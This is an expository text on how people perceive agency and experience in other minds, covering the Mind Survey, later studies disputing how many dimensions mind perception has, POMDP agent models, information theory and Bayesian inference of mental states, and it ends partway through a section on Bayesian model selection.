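# Defining perceived agency and experience in computational terms

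## How people judge other minds, and how a mind is written as a model

Mind perception is an observer's judgment of which mental capacities another being, the target, has. People judge the minds of babies, pets, gods, machines and patients who cannot speak, mostly without noticing, and these judgments affect whom they blame and whom they are unwilling to hurt. Two judgments, perceived agency and perceived experience, account for much of what an observer thinks about a target. Perceived agency is how far the observer thinks the target can plan, remember, control itself and act. Perceived experience is how far the observer thinks the target can feel, for example, hunger, pain or joy.

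Psychologists measure perceived agency and experience with questionnaires. A computational definition would tie each one to a quantity that anyone could calculate from a description of the entity being judged. Under one proposal, agency is the complexity of what a mind represents and computes, and experience is its access to sensory information. Testing this proposal requires knowing what judgments people make and what it means to describe a mind mathematically.

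### The Mind Survey

The two-part scheme comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), published in *Science*. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that things have more or less mind along a single scale. Gray, Gray and Wegner tested this assumption with the Mind Survey, a website where visitors compared 13 characters two at a time.

Seven of the characters were human: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man six months into a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. Each visitor chose a survey about one of 18 mental capacities or one of six personal judgments, and compared the characters in all 78 possible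 pairs. In the hunger survey, for example, visitors judged which character in each pair was more capable of feeling hungry. They answered on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. A total of 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. Their average age was 30, 64% were women, 78% were white, 70% were Christian, and most had followed links from psychology websites, so they are not a representative sample of people in general.

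Gray and colleagues averaged each character's ratings for each capacity, which gave them 18 columns of 13 numbers. They then looked for columns that rose and fell together. Characters that scored high on fear also scored high on pain, for instance, so one underlying factor could account for both. Principal components analysis, the standard tool for finding such factors, gives each one an eigenvalue. Here, an eigenvalue of 1 means that the factor accounts for as much variation as one capacity contributes, out of a total of 18. Two factors had eigenvalues above 1. The larger, at 15.85, accounted for 88% of the variance, and the smaller, at 1.46, for 8%.

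The psychologists then rotated the two axes so that each capacity lay as close as possible to one of them. Eleven capacities fell mainly under a factor they named Experience, and seven under one they named Agency. The loadings below are each capacity's correlations with the two factors.

| Capacity | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | .97 | .18 |
| Morality | .93 | .35 |
| Memory | .91 | .33 |
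| Emotion recognition | .83 | .54 |
| Planning | .82 | .55 |
| Communication | .74 | .66 |
| Thought | .73 | .68 |
| Hunger | .15 | .97 |
| Fear | .31 | .93 |
| Pain | .41 | .89 |
| Pleasure | .51 | .85 |
| Rage | .58 | .78 |
| Desire | .64 | .76 |
| Personality | .68 | .72 |
| Consciousness | .69 | .71 |
| Pride | .69 | .71 |
| Embarrassment | .65 | .70 |
| Joy | .60 | .67 |

Hunger belongs almost entirely to Experience, and self-control almost entirely to Agency. Capacities near the bottom of each group are less clearly divided. For example, consciousness, which the survey described as having experiences and being aware of things, loads only 0.02 higher on Experience than on Agency.

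The rotated factors have almost equal weight, about 8.7 for Experience and 8.6 for Agency, when the loadings in the table are squared and added. The eigenvalues make Experience look eleven times as important because they describe the factors before rotation, when the first factor includes whatever all 18 capacities have in common. The large first eigenvalue does show that characters who scored well on one capacity tended to score well on nearly all of them. The old single-scale view therefore had some basis, and *Perceived AGI* (2026) notes that later psychologists have continued to disagree about the number of dimensions, with some arguing for three and others for a single continuum.

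Still, some characters scored very differently on the two scales. *What does it mean to have a mind?*, Harvard University's account of the study, describes the scores. Normal adults, including the respondent, scored highest on both dimensions, and the dead woman scored on neither. The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, while God had the reverse. The fetus and the man in the vegetative state scored low on agency and in the middle on experience, perhaps because respondents disagreed about whether they can feel. Kismet's agency fell between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old's, while its experience was about that of a dead person, according to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a later study of how people perceive minds in AI systems.

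The six surveys of personal judgments linked the two dimensions to moral questions. In one, respondents judged which of two characters would be more deserving of punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, these judgments correlated at r = 0.82 with Agency and only 0.22 with Experience. In another, respondents judged which character they would find it more painful to harm, if forced to harm one. These judgments correlated at r = 0.85 with Experience and only 0.26 with Agency. Both differences were statistically significant. The remaining four judgments (liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy, thinking it has a soul) correlated with both dimensions, at r = 0.38 to 0.72.

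Gray and colleagues connected this to a distinction they trace to Aristotle, between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. People hold an entity responsible when they perceive agency in it and grant it rights when they perceive experience in it, and both judgments come in degrees. For example, *Moral typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) says that people hold an adult responsible more often than a child, and see the child as more vulnerable to harm. Researchers now apply the same pairing to machines, as *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) does to AI companions.

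Each of these correlations rests on 13 points, so a character as unusual as God can change it considerably. The correlations also don't establish that seeing agency in someone causes people to blame them. But the contrast between punishment and harm is large, and it runs in opposite directions on the two questions, which a single scale of "more mind" could not easily produce.

### Perceived minds and real ones

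Gray and colleagues asked people about a frog rather than examining one. For God and the dead woman, they explicitly instructed respondents on the website to draw on their personal beliefs.

The answers also depended on who was answering. Gray and colleagues divided their respondents into two groups in nine different ways, including by age, politics, religious belief and dog ownership, and compared the groups' scores for every character on both dimensions. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 were significant, and chance alone would produce about a dozen, so no single difference is very reliable. With that caveat, Republicans saw more agency than Democrats did in the fetus and less in the robot Kismet, and firm believers in an afterlife saw less agency in most of the people and animals and more in God. Since everyone rated the same robot, any real difference in Kismet's ratings comes from the observers.

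People's ratings of the same target can also change. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* describes an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading three short prompts with its replies. People can also use mental terms without believing that they literally apply. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that someone may treat a car or a clock as though it had a mind while knowing that a real mental state might require, say, a brain.

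An observer can be right about a robot's behavior and wrong about the mechanism behind it. In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme trained simulated robots to turn toward the side where a light had appeared earlier. Seeing the light changed the strengths of the connections between a robot's sensors and motors, so it later reacted differently to the same walls. Ziemke and Thieme note that anyone watching such a robot succeed will readily credit it with some kind of representation of the light. Such a representation is usually understood as a pattern of activity inside the network that lasts through the delay and stands in for the light, but these robots relied on the changed connections instead.

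A definition of perceived agency succeeds if it predicts observers' judgments. Even a perfect fit to people's ratings would not establish whether the target is actually an agent or feels anything.

### What an exact definition has to supply

Defining perceived agency or perceived experience exactly requires an object to measure, a quantity to calculate from it, and a rule that connects that quantity to people's ratings.

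The object must be an agent model, which is a description of the frog as the observer understands it: what the frog senses, remembers and wants, and how it chooses. The calculation cannot use the frog's full biological detail, because hardly any observer knows it. The quantity is a number that follows from the model, such as how many different things the frog can remember.

People tend to forget that a computational definition of perceived agency needs a rule linking the defined quantity to people's ratings. Without one, no rating could contradict the definition. The Mind Survey yields comparisons between characters, so a weak rule would specify only that the target with the larger quantity gets the higher rating. A stronger rule would also specify how much higher, including whether doubling the quantity doubles the rating or raises it only slightly.

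### The parts of an agent model

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a widely used form of agent model. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) borrowed it from operations research and set it out for artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. It has a map, but its wheels sometimes carry it too far, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner.

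The model starts from the **world state**, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the robot, this is mainly its location. The state can also include facts about the target's own body, such as how long ago it ate. The target has a set of actions, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

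The target receives signals instead of seeing the state directly. The **observation function** gives the probability of each signal in each state (in Kaelbling and colleagues' version, it can also depend on the action just taken). The world state may be the same for a sighted animal and a blind one in the same room, but their observation functions differ. Signals in the model can come from inside the body, such as from an empty stomach, or from outside it, such as a flash of light.

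The next part is the target's **memory** or **belief**, which is whatever it carries forward from past to future. A target may have no memory, in which case it can respond only to its latest signal and does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Kaelbling and colleagues call this "hardly a promising approach" for the office robot. Acting partly at random helps somewhat, because a fixed response can trap the robot in a loop, but the robot needs memory to do really well.

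There are two common ways to write such a model. One is to list the target's memory states, the distinct internal conditions it can be in. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon's 1948 paper that founded information theory, describes machines with a finite internal memory this way. It uses two functions, which both take the present input and the present internal state. The first gives the output, and the second gives the next internal state. These two functions are enough to describe a light switch or something much more intelligent.

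The other way is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. An agent starts on one of those three without knowing which, so it gives each a probability of one third. It tries to step east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and does not reach the goal. The second and fourth squares now have a probability of 0.45 each, and the first has 0.10. If the agent tries to step east again and still does not reach the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 0.736. The agent now has a fair idea of where it is, even though the three squares look identical. Once it has computed its belief state correctly, it can discard the record of what it did and saw, because that record contains no further information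 about where it is now.

The **goal** is represented by a reward, a number for each action in each state. The target tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The last part is the **policy**, the rule the target uses to choose an action based on its current signal, memory or belief.

A policy can arise in different ways. A target may already have the right responses stored, through training or instinct. Or it may work them out by considering, for each action it could take, which states might follow, how likely each one is, and how much reward it could expect from there on. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, call the first approach model-free and the second model-based, and the two can produce exactly the same behavior.

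### Bits, mutual information and Bayes' rule

Several candidate definitions of agency and experience use the units of information theory. One **bit** is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A switch with two stable positions can store one bit. Two such switches have four possible combinations and can store two bits, and each further switch doubles the number of combinations and adds one bit.

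When the possibilities are not equally likely there is less to find out. Somebody who is nearly sure that it will rain learns little from seeing rain. Shannon wanted a measure of uncertainty that would cover such cases, and wrote down what any reasonable measure should do. It should vary smoothly with the probabilities. It should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. And it should give consistent totals if one choice is split into two successive ones. Only one formula satisfies all three demands, apart from the choice of unit:

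$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

This is the entropy of X, in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Shannon included the proof to lend the definition "a certain plausibility", but he held that the definition's real justification would lie in its consequences. That is a sensible standard for definitions of agency and experience too.

**Mutual information** is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

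$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Shannon used the quantity in 1948 as the rate at which a noisy line transmits information, and others named it later. His example shows why the rate is not simply the number of correct symbols per second. A line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets 1% of them wrong. It transmits less than 990 bits a second because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty gives 919 bits a second. If the noise is so bad that the symbols received are unrelated to those sent, half of them will still match by chance. Counting matches would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty gives the correct rate of zero.

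Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, so the order of the variables doesn't matter. It does not depend on meaning, which Shannon set aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a bit about the location of food counts as much as a bit about the pattern on the wallpaper.

**Bayes' rule** says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For each hypothesis, take its probability beforehand (the prior), multiply it by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescale the results so that they add up to one. What comes out is the posterior:

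$$P(\text{hypothesis}\mid\text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{hypothesis}) \times P(\text{hypothesis})$$

An observer can apply this to a mind, using behavior as evidence. In a scenario from *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a hungry student leaves the office to get lunch. Three food trucks sometimes come to campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, rounds the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 people who watched this judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had believed the Mexican truck was around the corner, even though no Mexican truck appears in the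 scene.

Bayes' rule can reproduce that judgment. The hypotheses are combinations of what the student wants and what the student believed at the start. For each combination, Baker and colleagues compute how probable the walk would be, using a POMDP of the student. The POMDP specifies what the student can see from each position, how seeing it changes the student's beliefs, and how the student acts on those beliefs and desires. The model student usually takes the best action and sometimes a worse one, as people do. Someone who liked Lebanese food best would have stopped at the Lebanese truck, and someone who liked Korean food best would have had little reason to go around the corner, so those hypotheses become less probable. *Mental inference* uses the same rule to compare different kinds of mind.

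### A maze and four creatures

We can compare the definitions using a small example, a T-shaped maze. A creature starts at the foot, walks up the corridor, and turns left or right at the junction. Food lies at the end of one arm and is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A light at the start shows which arm has the food, but the creature can no longer see the light when it reaches the junction.

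Researchers have long used mazes like this to study short-term memory. Ziemke and Thieme tested robots in one called the road sign problem. Bakker's influential 2001 version, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, varied the corridor from 5 to 70 steps to see how long a neural network could remember the sign. The task is appealing because memory is the only hard part. The network has to remember a single bit, and without it can only guess. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) still uses the design, with corridors of up to 80 steps.

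How well an agent remembers can change how it gathers information and acts. *More Than Irrational* (2025) put simulated agents with different memories into a T-shaped maze where finding the cue to the correct arm required a detour. An agent with perfect memory looked at the cue once and went to the correct arm. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it learned to look for longer, and with a 70% chance, it learned to go back and check again. An agent with no memory guessed without looking at the cue.

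The four creatures here are simpler, and the light is in plain view for any of them that can see.

| Creature | Sees the light? | Carries the side to the junction? | How it chooses | Turn at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | Guesses | Random |
| Forgetful | Yes | No | Guesses | Random |
| Remembering | Yes | Yes | Follows the stored side | Correct 95% of the time |
| Planning | Yes | Yes | Works out a route from a map | Correct 95% of the time |

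All four creatures live in the same world, with the same possible states and food to find. The blind and forgetful creatures differ in their observation functions, because only the forgetful one receives a signal from the light. The forgetful creature would become the remembering creature if it had two memory states, one for left and one for right, and a policy that used them. The planning creature also has to see the light and remember the side to do as well as it does. The remembering creature has a ready response for each side, while the planning creature uses a map of the maze to work out which moves will lead to the food.

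Someone who sees only the turns at the junction cannot tell the blind creature from the forgetful one, or the remembering creature from the planner.

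## Which judgments a definition has to explain

In the Mind Survey, judgments about 18 capacities fell along two dimensions. Later studies that changed the questionnaire, the characters or the country have found one, three or even four dimensions. Calculating one number for a frog's agency and another for its experience assumes that people's judgments of other minds vary in about two ways. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on where these counts come from and why they differ.

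### From ratings to dimensions

Factor analysis starts from a table of ratings with one column for each capacity. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns (780 correlations for 40 capacities) and looks for a few unobserved factors that could produce them all. Each capacity gets a loading on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two capacities should be close to the sum of the products of their loadings. Two capacities that both load 0.9 on one factor and zero on the others should correlate at 0.81, and two that load on entirely different factors should not correlate. Gray and colleagues used principal components analysis, a closely related method that usually gives similar dimensions.

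The researcher then has to decide how many factors to keep, and this step leaves the most room for judgment. A common rule, keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, can keep too many, because even unrelated columns correlate slightly by chance in any finite sample, and these correlations can combine into a factor that passes the threshold. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher shuffles the table hundreds of times, which destroys any real relationships, and keeps only the factors at least as large as those in the shuffled tables.

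The choice of rule can greatly change the number of dimensions found. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) asked 100 people which of 60 mental capacities they would want in a home robot. The eigenvalue rule and another traditional test gave estimates of 6 to 13 dimensions, while parallel analysis gave 3 or 4.

Finally, the researcher rotates the axes and names them. Rotation changes the loadings but not how well the factors jointly account for the ratings. "Agency" and "experience" are therefore names for one convenient choice of axes.

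The result also depends on what each row of the table represents. In the Mind Survey, each row was a character and held the average of everyone's answers about it. A researcher can instead ask each person to rate a single character on many capacities, and make each person's answers a row. Two capacities can then also correlate because people who attribute one of them to a character tend to attribute the other.

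Correlations across characters and correlations across people can give different answers. Suppose everyone agrees that a dog can see and feel pain and that a stapler can do neither. Across these two characters, judgments of seeing and pain are perfectly correlated. Now suppose 200 people rate one robot. Half think its camera lets it see, half think it doesn't, and the same small number in each half think it can feel pain. Knowing whether one of these people thinks the robot sees doesn't help predict whether they think it feels pain. Averaging their answers would lose this information, because it would leave only one score for seeing and one for pain.

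### Body, heart and mind

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that the Mind Survey had shown how people compare beings, which is a separate question from how they divide up mental life itself. To study the second question, they asked American adults to rate, from 0 to 6, how capable a character was of each of 40 capacities, including close variants of the original 18.

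In Weisman and colleagues' first study, 405 people each rated either a beetle or a robot. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about them, whereas nearly everyone would give a human adult the highest ratings. The second study repeated the first with 406 new people. In the third, participants rated the beetle and the robot side by side. The paper gives the size of this third sample as 400 in one place and 200 in another. Every count in its demographic table is even, which suggests that 200 people were each counted twice, once for each character. In the fourth study, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, including a stapler, a microbe, a chimpanzee and a human adult.

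All four studies produced the same three factors. The largest, body, covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. Heart covers embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with telling right from wrong and self-restraint. Mind covers seeing, hearing, remembering, making choices and working toward a goal. Body accounted for 35–40% of the variance, heart for 26–31% and mind for 16–20%. Five capacities matter especially for the proposed definitions, and their loadings were steady:

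| Capacity | Factor | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | Body | .92 | .91 | .92 | .84 |
| Experiencing pain | Body | .92 | .90 | .90 | .86 |
| Seeing things | Mind | .63 | .65 | .55 | .67 |
| Detecting sounds | Mind | .61 | .71 | .65 | .75 |
| Remembering things | Mind | .71 | .70 | .65 | .71 |

The three-factor loadings from the first study imply a correlation of about 0.41 between hearing and remembering, and about 0.02 between hearing and hunger. Seeing fits this pattern less clearly because it also loaded on the body factor, at 0.35 to 0.37 in the first three studies and 0.56 in the fourth.

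Agency and experience each split across more than one factor. Moral judgment and self-restraint, both from the original agency list, grouped with the social emotions in the heart factor. Memory and communication, from the same list, grouped with the senses in the mind factor. A definition of these factors would need three quantities, one of which would have to cover both memory and sight. The proposal under discussion separates memory from sight, counting the first as part of a mind's complexity and the second as part of its sensory access.

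Some of the pattern probably comes from the choice of characters. In the first study, "doing computations" loaded at −0.73 on the body factor, so people who said their character could feel hunger tended to say it couldn't do computations. This is probably because many of them were rating a beetle, while the others were rating a robot. When the list grew to 21 entities, the loading weakened to −0.40.

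Weisman and colleagues also repeated the Mind Survey. They had 248 adults compare the original 13 characters on the original 18 capacities, and found two dimensions much like agency and experience, accounting for 42% and 39% of the variance. They then ran the same kind of comparison with their own 40 capacities and another 549 adults. They again found two dimensions, which indicates that the longer list was not the source of the three factors. The two-part result is therefore easy to reproduce, and it comes from the method of comparing characters.

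In that last survey, the senses did not fit clearly into either dimension. Seeing loaded 0.71 on the dimension resembling agency and 0.51 on the one resembling experience, while hearing loaded 0.48 and 0.49, respectively. The original survey could not have shown this because its 18 capacities included no senses.

Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025), in *A question of perspective*, put the two results together by separating differences between the beings judged from differences between the people judging them, and running a factor analysis on each. In two online samples, of 157 and 150 people, differences between beings gave two dimensions in line with agency and experience, while differences between judges gave three in line with body, heart and mind. People seem to agree fairly well that a dog feels more than a robot does, and to disagree with one another along different dimensions.

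### Other questionnaires and other countries

Malle also found three dimensions, but grouped the capacities differently. In the first of several studies, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, including a robot, a rabbit and a city council, on 28 capacities. The Affect dimension included hunger, pain, anger and joy. Moral and Mental Regulation combined values and shame with deliberating and choosing. Reality Interaction included perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. A second study, with 54 capacities and 415 adults, produced much the same three dimensions. Under some conditions there were five, because Affect split into negative and positive feelings, and Moral and Mental Regulation split into moral and social thinking.

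Perception and memory fall in the same dimension here too. Malle holds that the capacities in a dimension belong together because they work together. For example, a creature perceives something, knows it, remembers it and tells others. A formal definition could treat these as stages in one flow of information, but it would need something else to cover affect and morality.

Most of these participants were American. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, found the familiar two factors among 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students. Among 291 people in Fiji, some Indigenous and some of Indian descent, they found a third factor for social relationships. The Fijians' three factors for human minds also differed from their three for gods. According to UMass Amherst, a team of anthropologists and psychologists has asked adults and children in five cultures similar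 questions. In every culture, people separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations. People grouped social emotions sometimes with the body, sometimes with the mind, and sometimes separately.

Asking a different question can also change which dimension the senses fall on. Meng, Oguni and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Mind Grow?*, asked adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States when various mental capacities first emerge. In all six countries, the answers fell along two dimensions. Seeing was on the earlier-developing dimension, with fear, hunger and pain. Remembering events and making choices were on the later one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow*. Of all these results, this one fits the proposed pair of definitions best, although participants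 judged when capacities appear rather than how much of them a being has.

Asking about particular ages gives less clear-cut results. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025) had 301 American adults rate newborns, nine-month-olds and five-year-olds on 60 capacities, and settled on four factors: bodily sensation, negative affect, social connection, and cognition and control. Hearing now loaded on bodily sensation with hunger and pain, while seeing was split between bodily sensation and social connection. The negative-affect factor was weak, with no loading above about 0.45, and they kept it partly because negative affect matters clinically. They compare capacities to paint colors mixed from a few basic pigments, so a capacity like seeing can draw on two factors rather than belong to only one.

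The number of factors can change even when the questionnaire stays the same. In *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (2019), people's ratings suggested two factors for a club and a company but three for their members.

Two factors do recur across studies. McMurtrie (2023), in *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found them with 181 participants, and *Edible agents with perceptible minds* (2026) reports them for ratings of an edible robot on the original 18 capacities. But for the edible robot, pride, consciousness, desire and personality all moved from the experience factor to the agency factor. Hunger, the purest marker of experience in 2007, loaded only 0.375 on the experience factor.

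### Why one dimension can hide two quantities

The strongest challenge to having two quantities comes from *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022). Three samples of 37 to 39 students rated 40 entities, and a fourth sample of 156 students rated 43. The entities included people of various ages, a cockroach, a whale, a chair, a virus, God, Google and the United Nations. Each student rated every entity on every capacity in their study, so to keep the task manageable, each study used only six to nine capacities from a pool of 11. The HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025) lists the 11: remembering, self-control, acting morally, hunger, fear, pleasure, pain, desire, sensing the environment, perceiving one's surroundings and being aware of time passing.

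The researchers counted the dimensions with nine methods, each applied to 500 random resamplings of the data. All nine methods indicated one dimension in two of the four samples, and eight did in the other two. A single component accounted for 79.69% to 84.78% of the variance. The results changed little whether students judged one entity at a time on every capacity or one capacity at a time for every entity.

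This is good evidence that people who think a being has a lot of one mental capacity usually think it has a lot of the others. It is weaker evidence against finer distinctions, because several factors are hard to detect with only six to nine capacities. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might change the result. The Mind Survey's first component explained even more of the variance, 88%, so the two data sets may be more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. Part of the disagreement is about whether the remaining variance should count as a separate dimension.

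Taken at face value, the result asks for a definition with a single output, a score for how much mind a being has. But two separate quantities could produce the same ratings if they rise together across the beings in the survey. Suppose half the capacities on a questionnaire follow one quantity exactly, the other half follow a second quantity exactly, and the two correlate at r. The first component's share of the variance is then

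$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

If two scores correlate at 0.6, one component accounts for 80% of their variance, and at 0.7 it accounts for 85%. Such correlations are realistic. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025), perceived agency and perceived experience correlated at r = 0.63 across a set of humans and animals. If these were the only two scores, one component would account for 81.5% of the variance. Real ratings also contain noise, so the formula shows only what is possible.

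The four maze creatures show how this can happen. Each creature gets a 1 or 0 for seeing the light and a 1 or 0 for having a memory. The blind creature scores 0 on both, the forgetful one scores 1 for seeing and 0 for memory, and the other two score 1 on both. Seeing and remembering are different abilities, since the forgetful creature has one without the other, yet the scores correlate at 0.58 and one component accounts for 79% of the variance. Adding a fifth creature that is blind but remembers which way it last turned lowers the correlation to 0.17 and the share to 58%, even though only the list of creatures has changed.

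Real surveys show a similar effect. In *Varieties of experience* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2016), an earlier report on three of the four studies above, the first factor before rotation accounted for 46–47% of the variance when people rated only a beetle and a robot, and for 63% when the list ran from a stapler to a human adult. Including both human adults and objects such as rocks and chairs almost guarantees a strong general dimension, because adults have all the mental capacities being rated and the objects have none.

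### Choosing the ratings to explain

If everyone pictures the frog in roughly the same way, one agent model of the frog gives one number for its agency. That number might explain why frogs get lower agency ratings than people, but it cannot explain why two observers disagree about frogs. That would take a separate model for each observer. It is therefore natural to explain the average rating of each being first, and Bögemann and colleagues found agency and experience in the differences between beings. Body, heart and mind become the better test once someone can write down what individual observers believe.

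A definition should also be tested against capacities that surveys classify consistently. Planning, memory and self-control have fallen on the agency side whenever researchers compared characters, and fear and pain on the experience side. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage all changed sides when Weisman and colleagues repeated the original survey, so misclassifying them counts only slightly against a definition. Surveys classify seeing and hearing just as inconsistently, but a theory that equates experience with sensory access still has to be tested against them.

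Keeping two quantities despite a high correlation makes sense if other judgments respond to them differently, as judgments about punishment and harm did in 2007. Otherwise, a single score would be simpler and would lose little. Finally, the survey has to include beings that rank high on one quantity and low on the other, such as the forgetful creature, which senses a good deal and retains nothing, or a blind creature with an excellent memory. A definition based on complexity and one based on sensory access would rank a rock, a mouse and an adult in the same order, so ratings of those three alone couldn't show which definition is better.

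## Inferring the kind of mind from behaviour

A computational definition of agency or experience uses values from the observer's model of the target, so it depends on how observers form that model, which they often do by watching the target. Suppose a dog walks past a full bowl of food. Its owner, who knows that the dog can smell, concludes that it isn't hungry. A stranger who suspects that the dog has lost its sense of smell might conclude that it didn't notice the food. The owner assumes what kind of mind the dog has and infers a mental state, in this case the lack of a desire, while the stranger is trying to work out what kind of mind it has: which signals reach it, what it can remember and how it chooses.

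### When the observer knows the kind of mind

The food-truck model of Baker and colleagues covers the owner's problem. It inverts planning, working backward from the student's walk to the beliefs and desires behind it. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(b_0,b_1,d,o,s\mid a)\;\propto\; P(a\mid b_1,d)\;P(b_1\mid o,b_0)\;P(o\mid s)\;P(b_0,d,s)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *o* is what the student sees, *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the student's beliefs before and after seeing it, *d* is the student's desires and *a* is the action. The last term is the prior, which is roughly even across the possible beliefs and desires. The other three terms describe how the student's mind works:

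- **Perception, P(o | s).** The student sees everything in an unobstructed straight line, in any direction.
- **Belief, P(b₁ | o, b₀).** The student updates the old belief by Bayes' rule.
- **Planning, P(a | b₁, d).** The student weighs the value of eating at each truck against a small cost for every step. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected value), where β sets how reliable the student is. At β = 2.5, the value that best fitted the first experiment, the student is about 12 times as likely to take an action as an alternative worth one unit less.

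In the first experiment, 16 people from an MIT subject pool watched short animations of a student walking among buildings and trucks. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the hidden parking spot. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's predictions for 73 animations.

In the second experiment, 176 US residents saw a person's path but not the three food carts, and judged where each cart was. They knew that the person liked the Afghan cart best, the Burmese cart second and the Colombian cart least, and that either of the first two might be closed. In one scenario, the person looks at the north spot, walks far enough to see the west spot, and goes back to the north. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. The Afghan cart must have been closed, or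 the person would have stopped there. If the west spot had held the Colombian cart, the person would have gone on to the Afghan cart in the east.

Baker and colleagues also tried three simpler models. In TrueBelief, the walker always knows where everything is. In NoCost, the walker ignores the effort of walking. MotionHeuristic leaves out the walker's mental states and predicts ratings from a weighted sum of cues, such as whether the walker moved toward a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings on scenarios that the researchers had not used to fit that model.

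| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief can't predict belief ratings because it assumes the student's beliefs are always true. A student who already knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have no reason to look behind the building. NoCost does badly because it assumes walking takes no effort, which makes a detour weak evidence of what the student hoped to find.

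The full model's advantage is less consistent than its correlations suggest. MotionHeuristic, which doesn't represent beliefs, predicted people's belief ratings about as well. The 73 animations fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's predictions about desires had no detectable relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). So the model captures which of the seven types people think they are watching, and smaller differences in layout hardly affect their judgments of desire. The second experiment is better evidence for mental-state reasoning, because MotionHeuristic did much worse than the full model there despite having 48 adjustable weights.

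All the students in this model have the same kind of mind. They see equally well, update their beliefs in the same way and plan equally reliably, and differ only in their beliefs, desires and surroundings. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) uses a similar model to interpret statements about what someone believes. That model draws a goal, a starting situation and an initial belief at random, but always uses the same rules for updating beliefs and choosing actions.

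Baker and colleagues compared their model with TrueBelief, in which the student knows everything and doesn't have to look. The two students have different kinds of mind, but the researchers compared them to find out what observers assume. The observers in the model never consider whether the student can see through walls. The researchers also left five further animations out of the analysis because the student's path didn't make sense for a rational agent. An observer who saw such a path might well start to doubt what kind of mind the student had. Baker and colleagues expect a complete account of how people understand minds to need both less and more sophisticated agent models.

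### Treating the kind of mind as a hypothesis

In *Mental inference*, Burger and Jara-Ettinger (2020) point out that people have a detailed sense of how minds differ, and can picture the minds of newborn babies, pets and even wild animals they rarely meet. But little is known about how people infer which kind of mind something has. Burger and Jara-Ettinger propose that they use Bayesian model selection. The observer has a range of generative models, each describing how one kind of mind produces behavior, and uses Bayes' rule to judge which of them the target's behavior supports.

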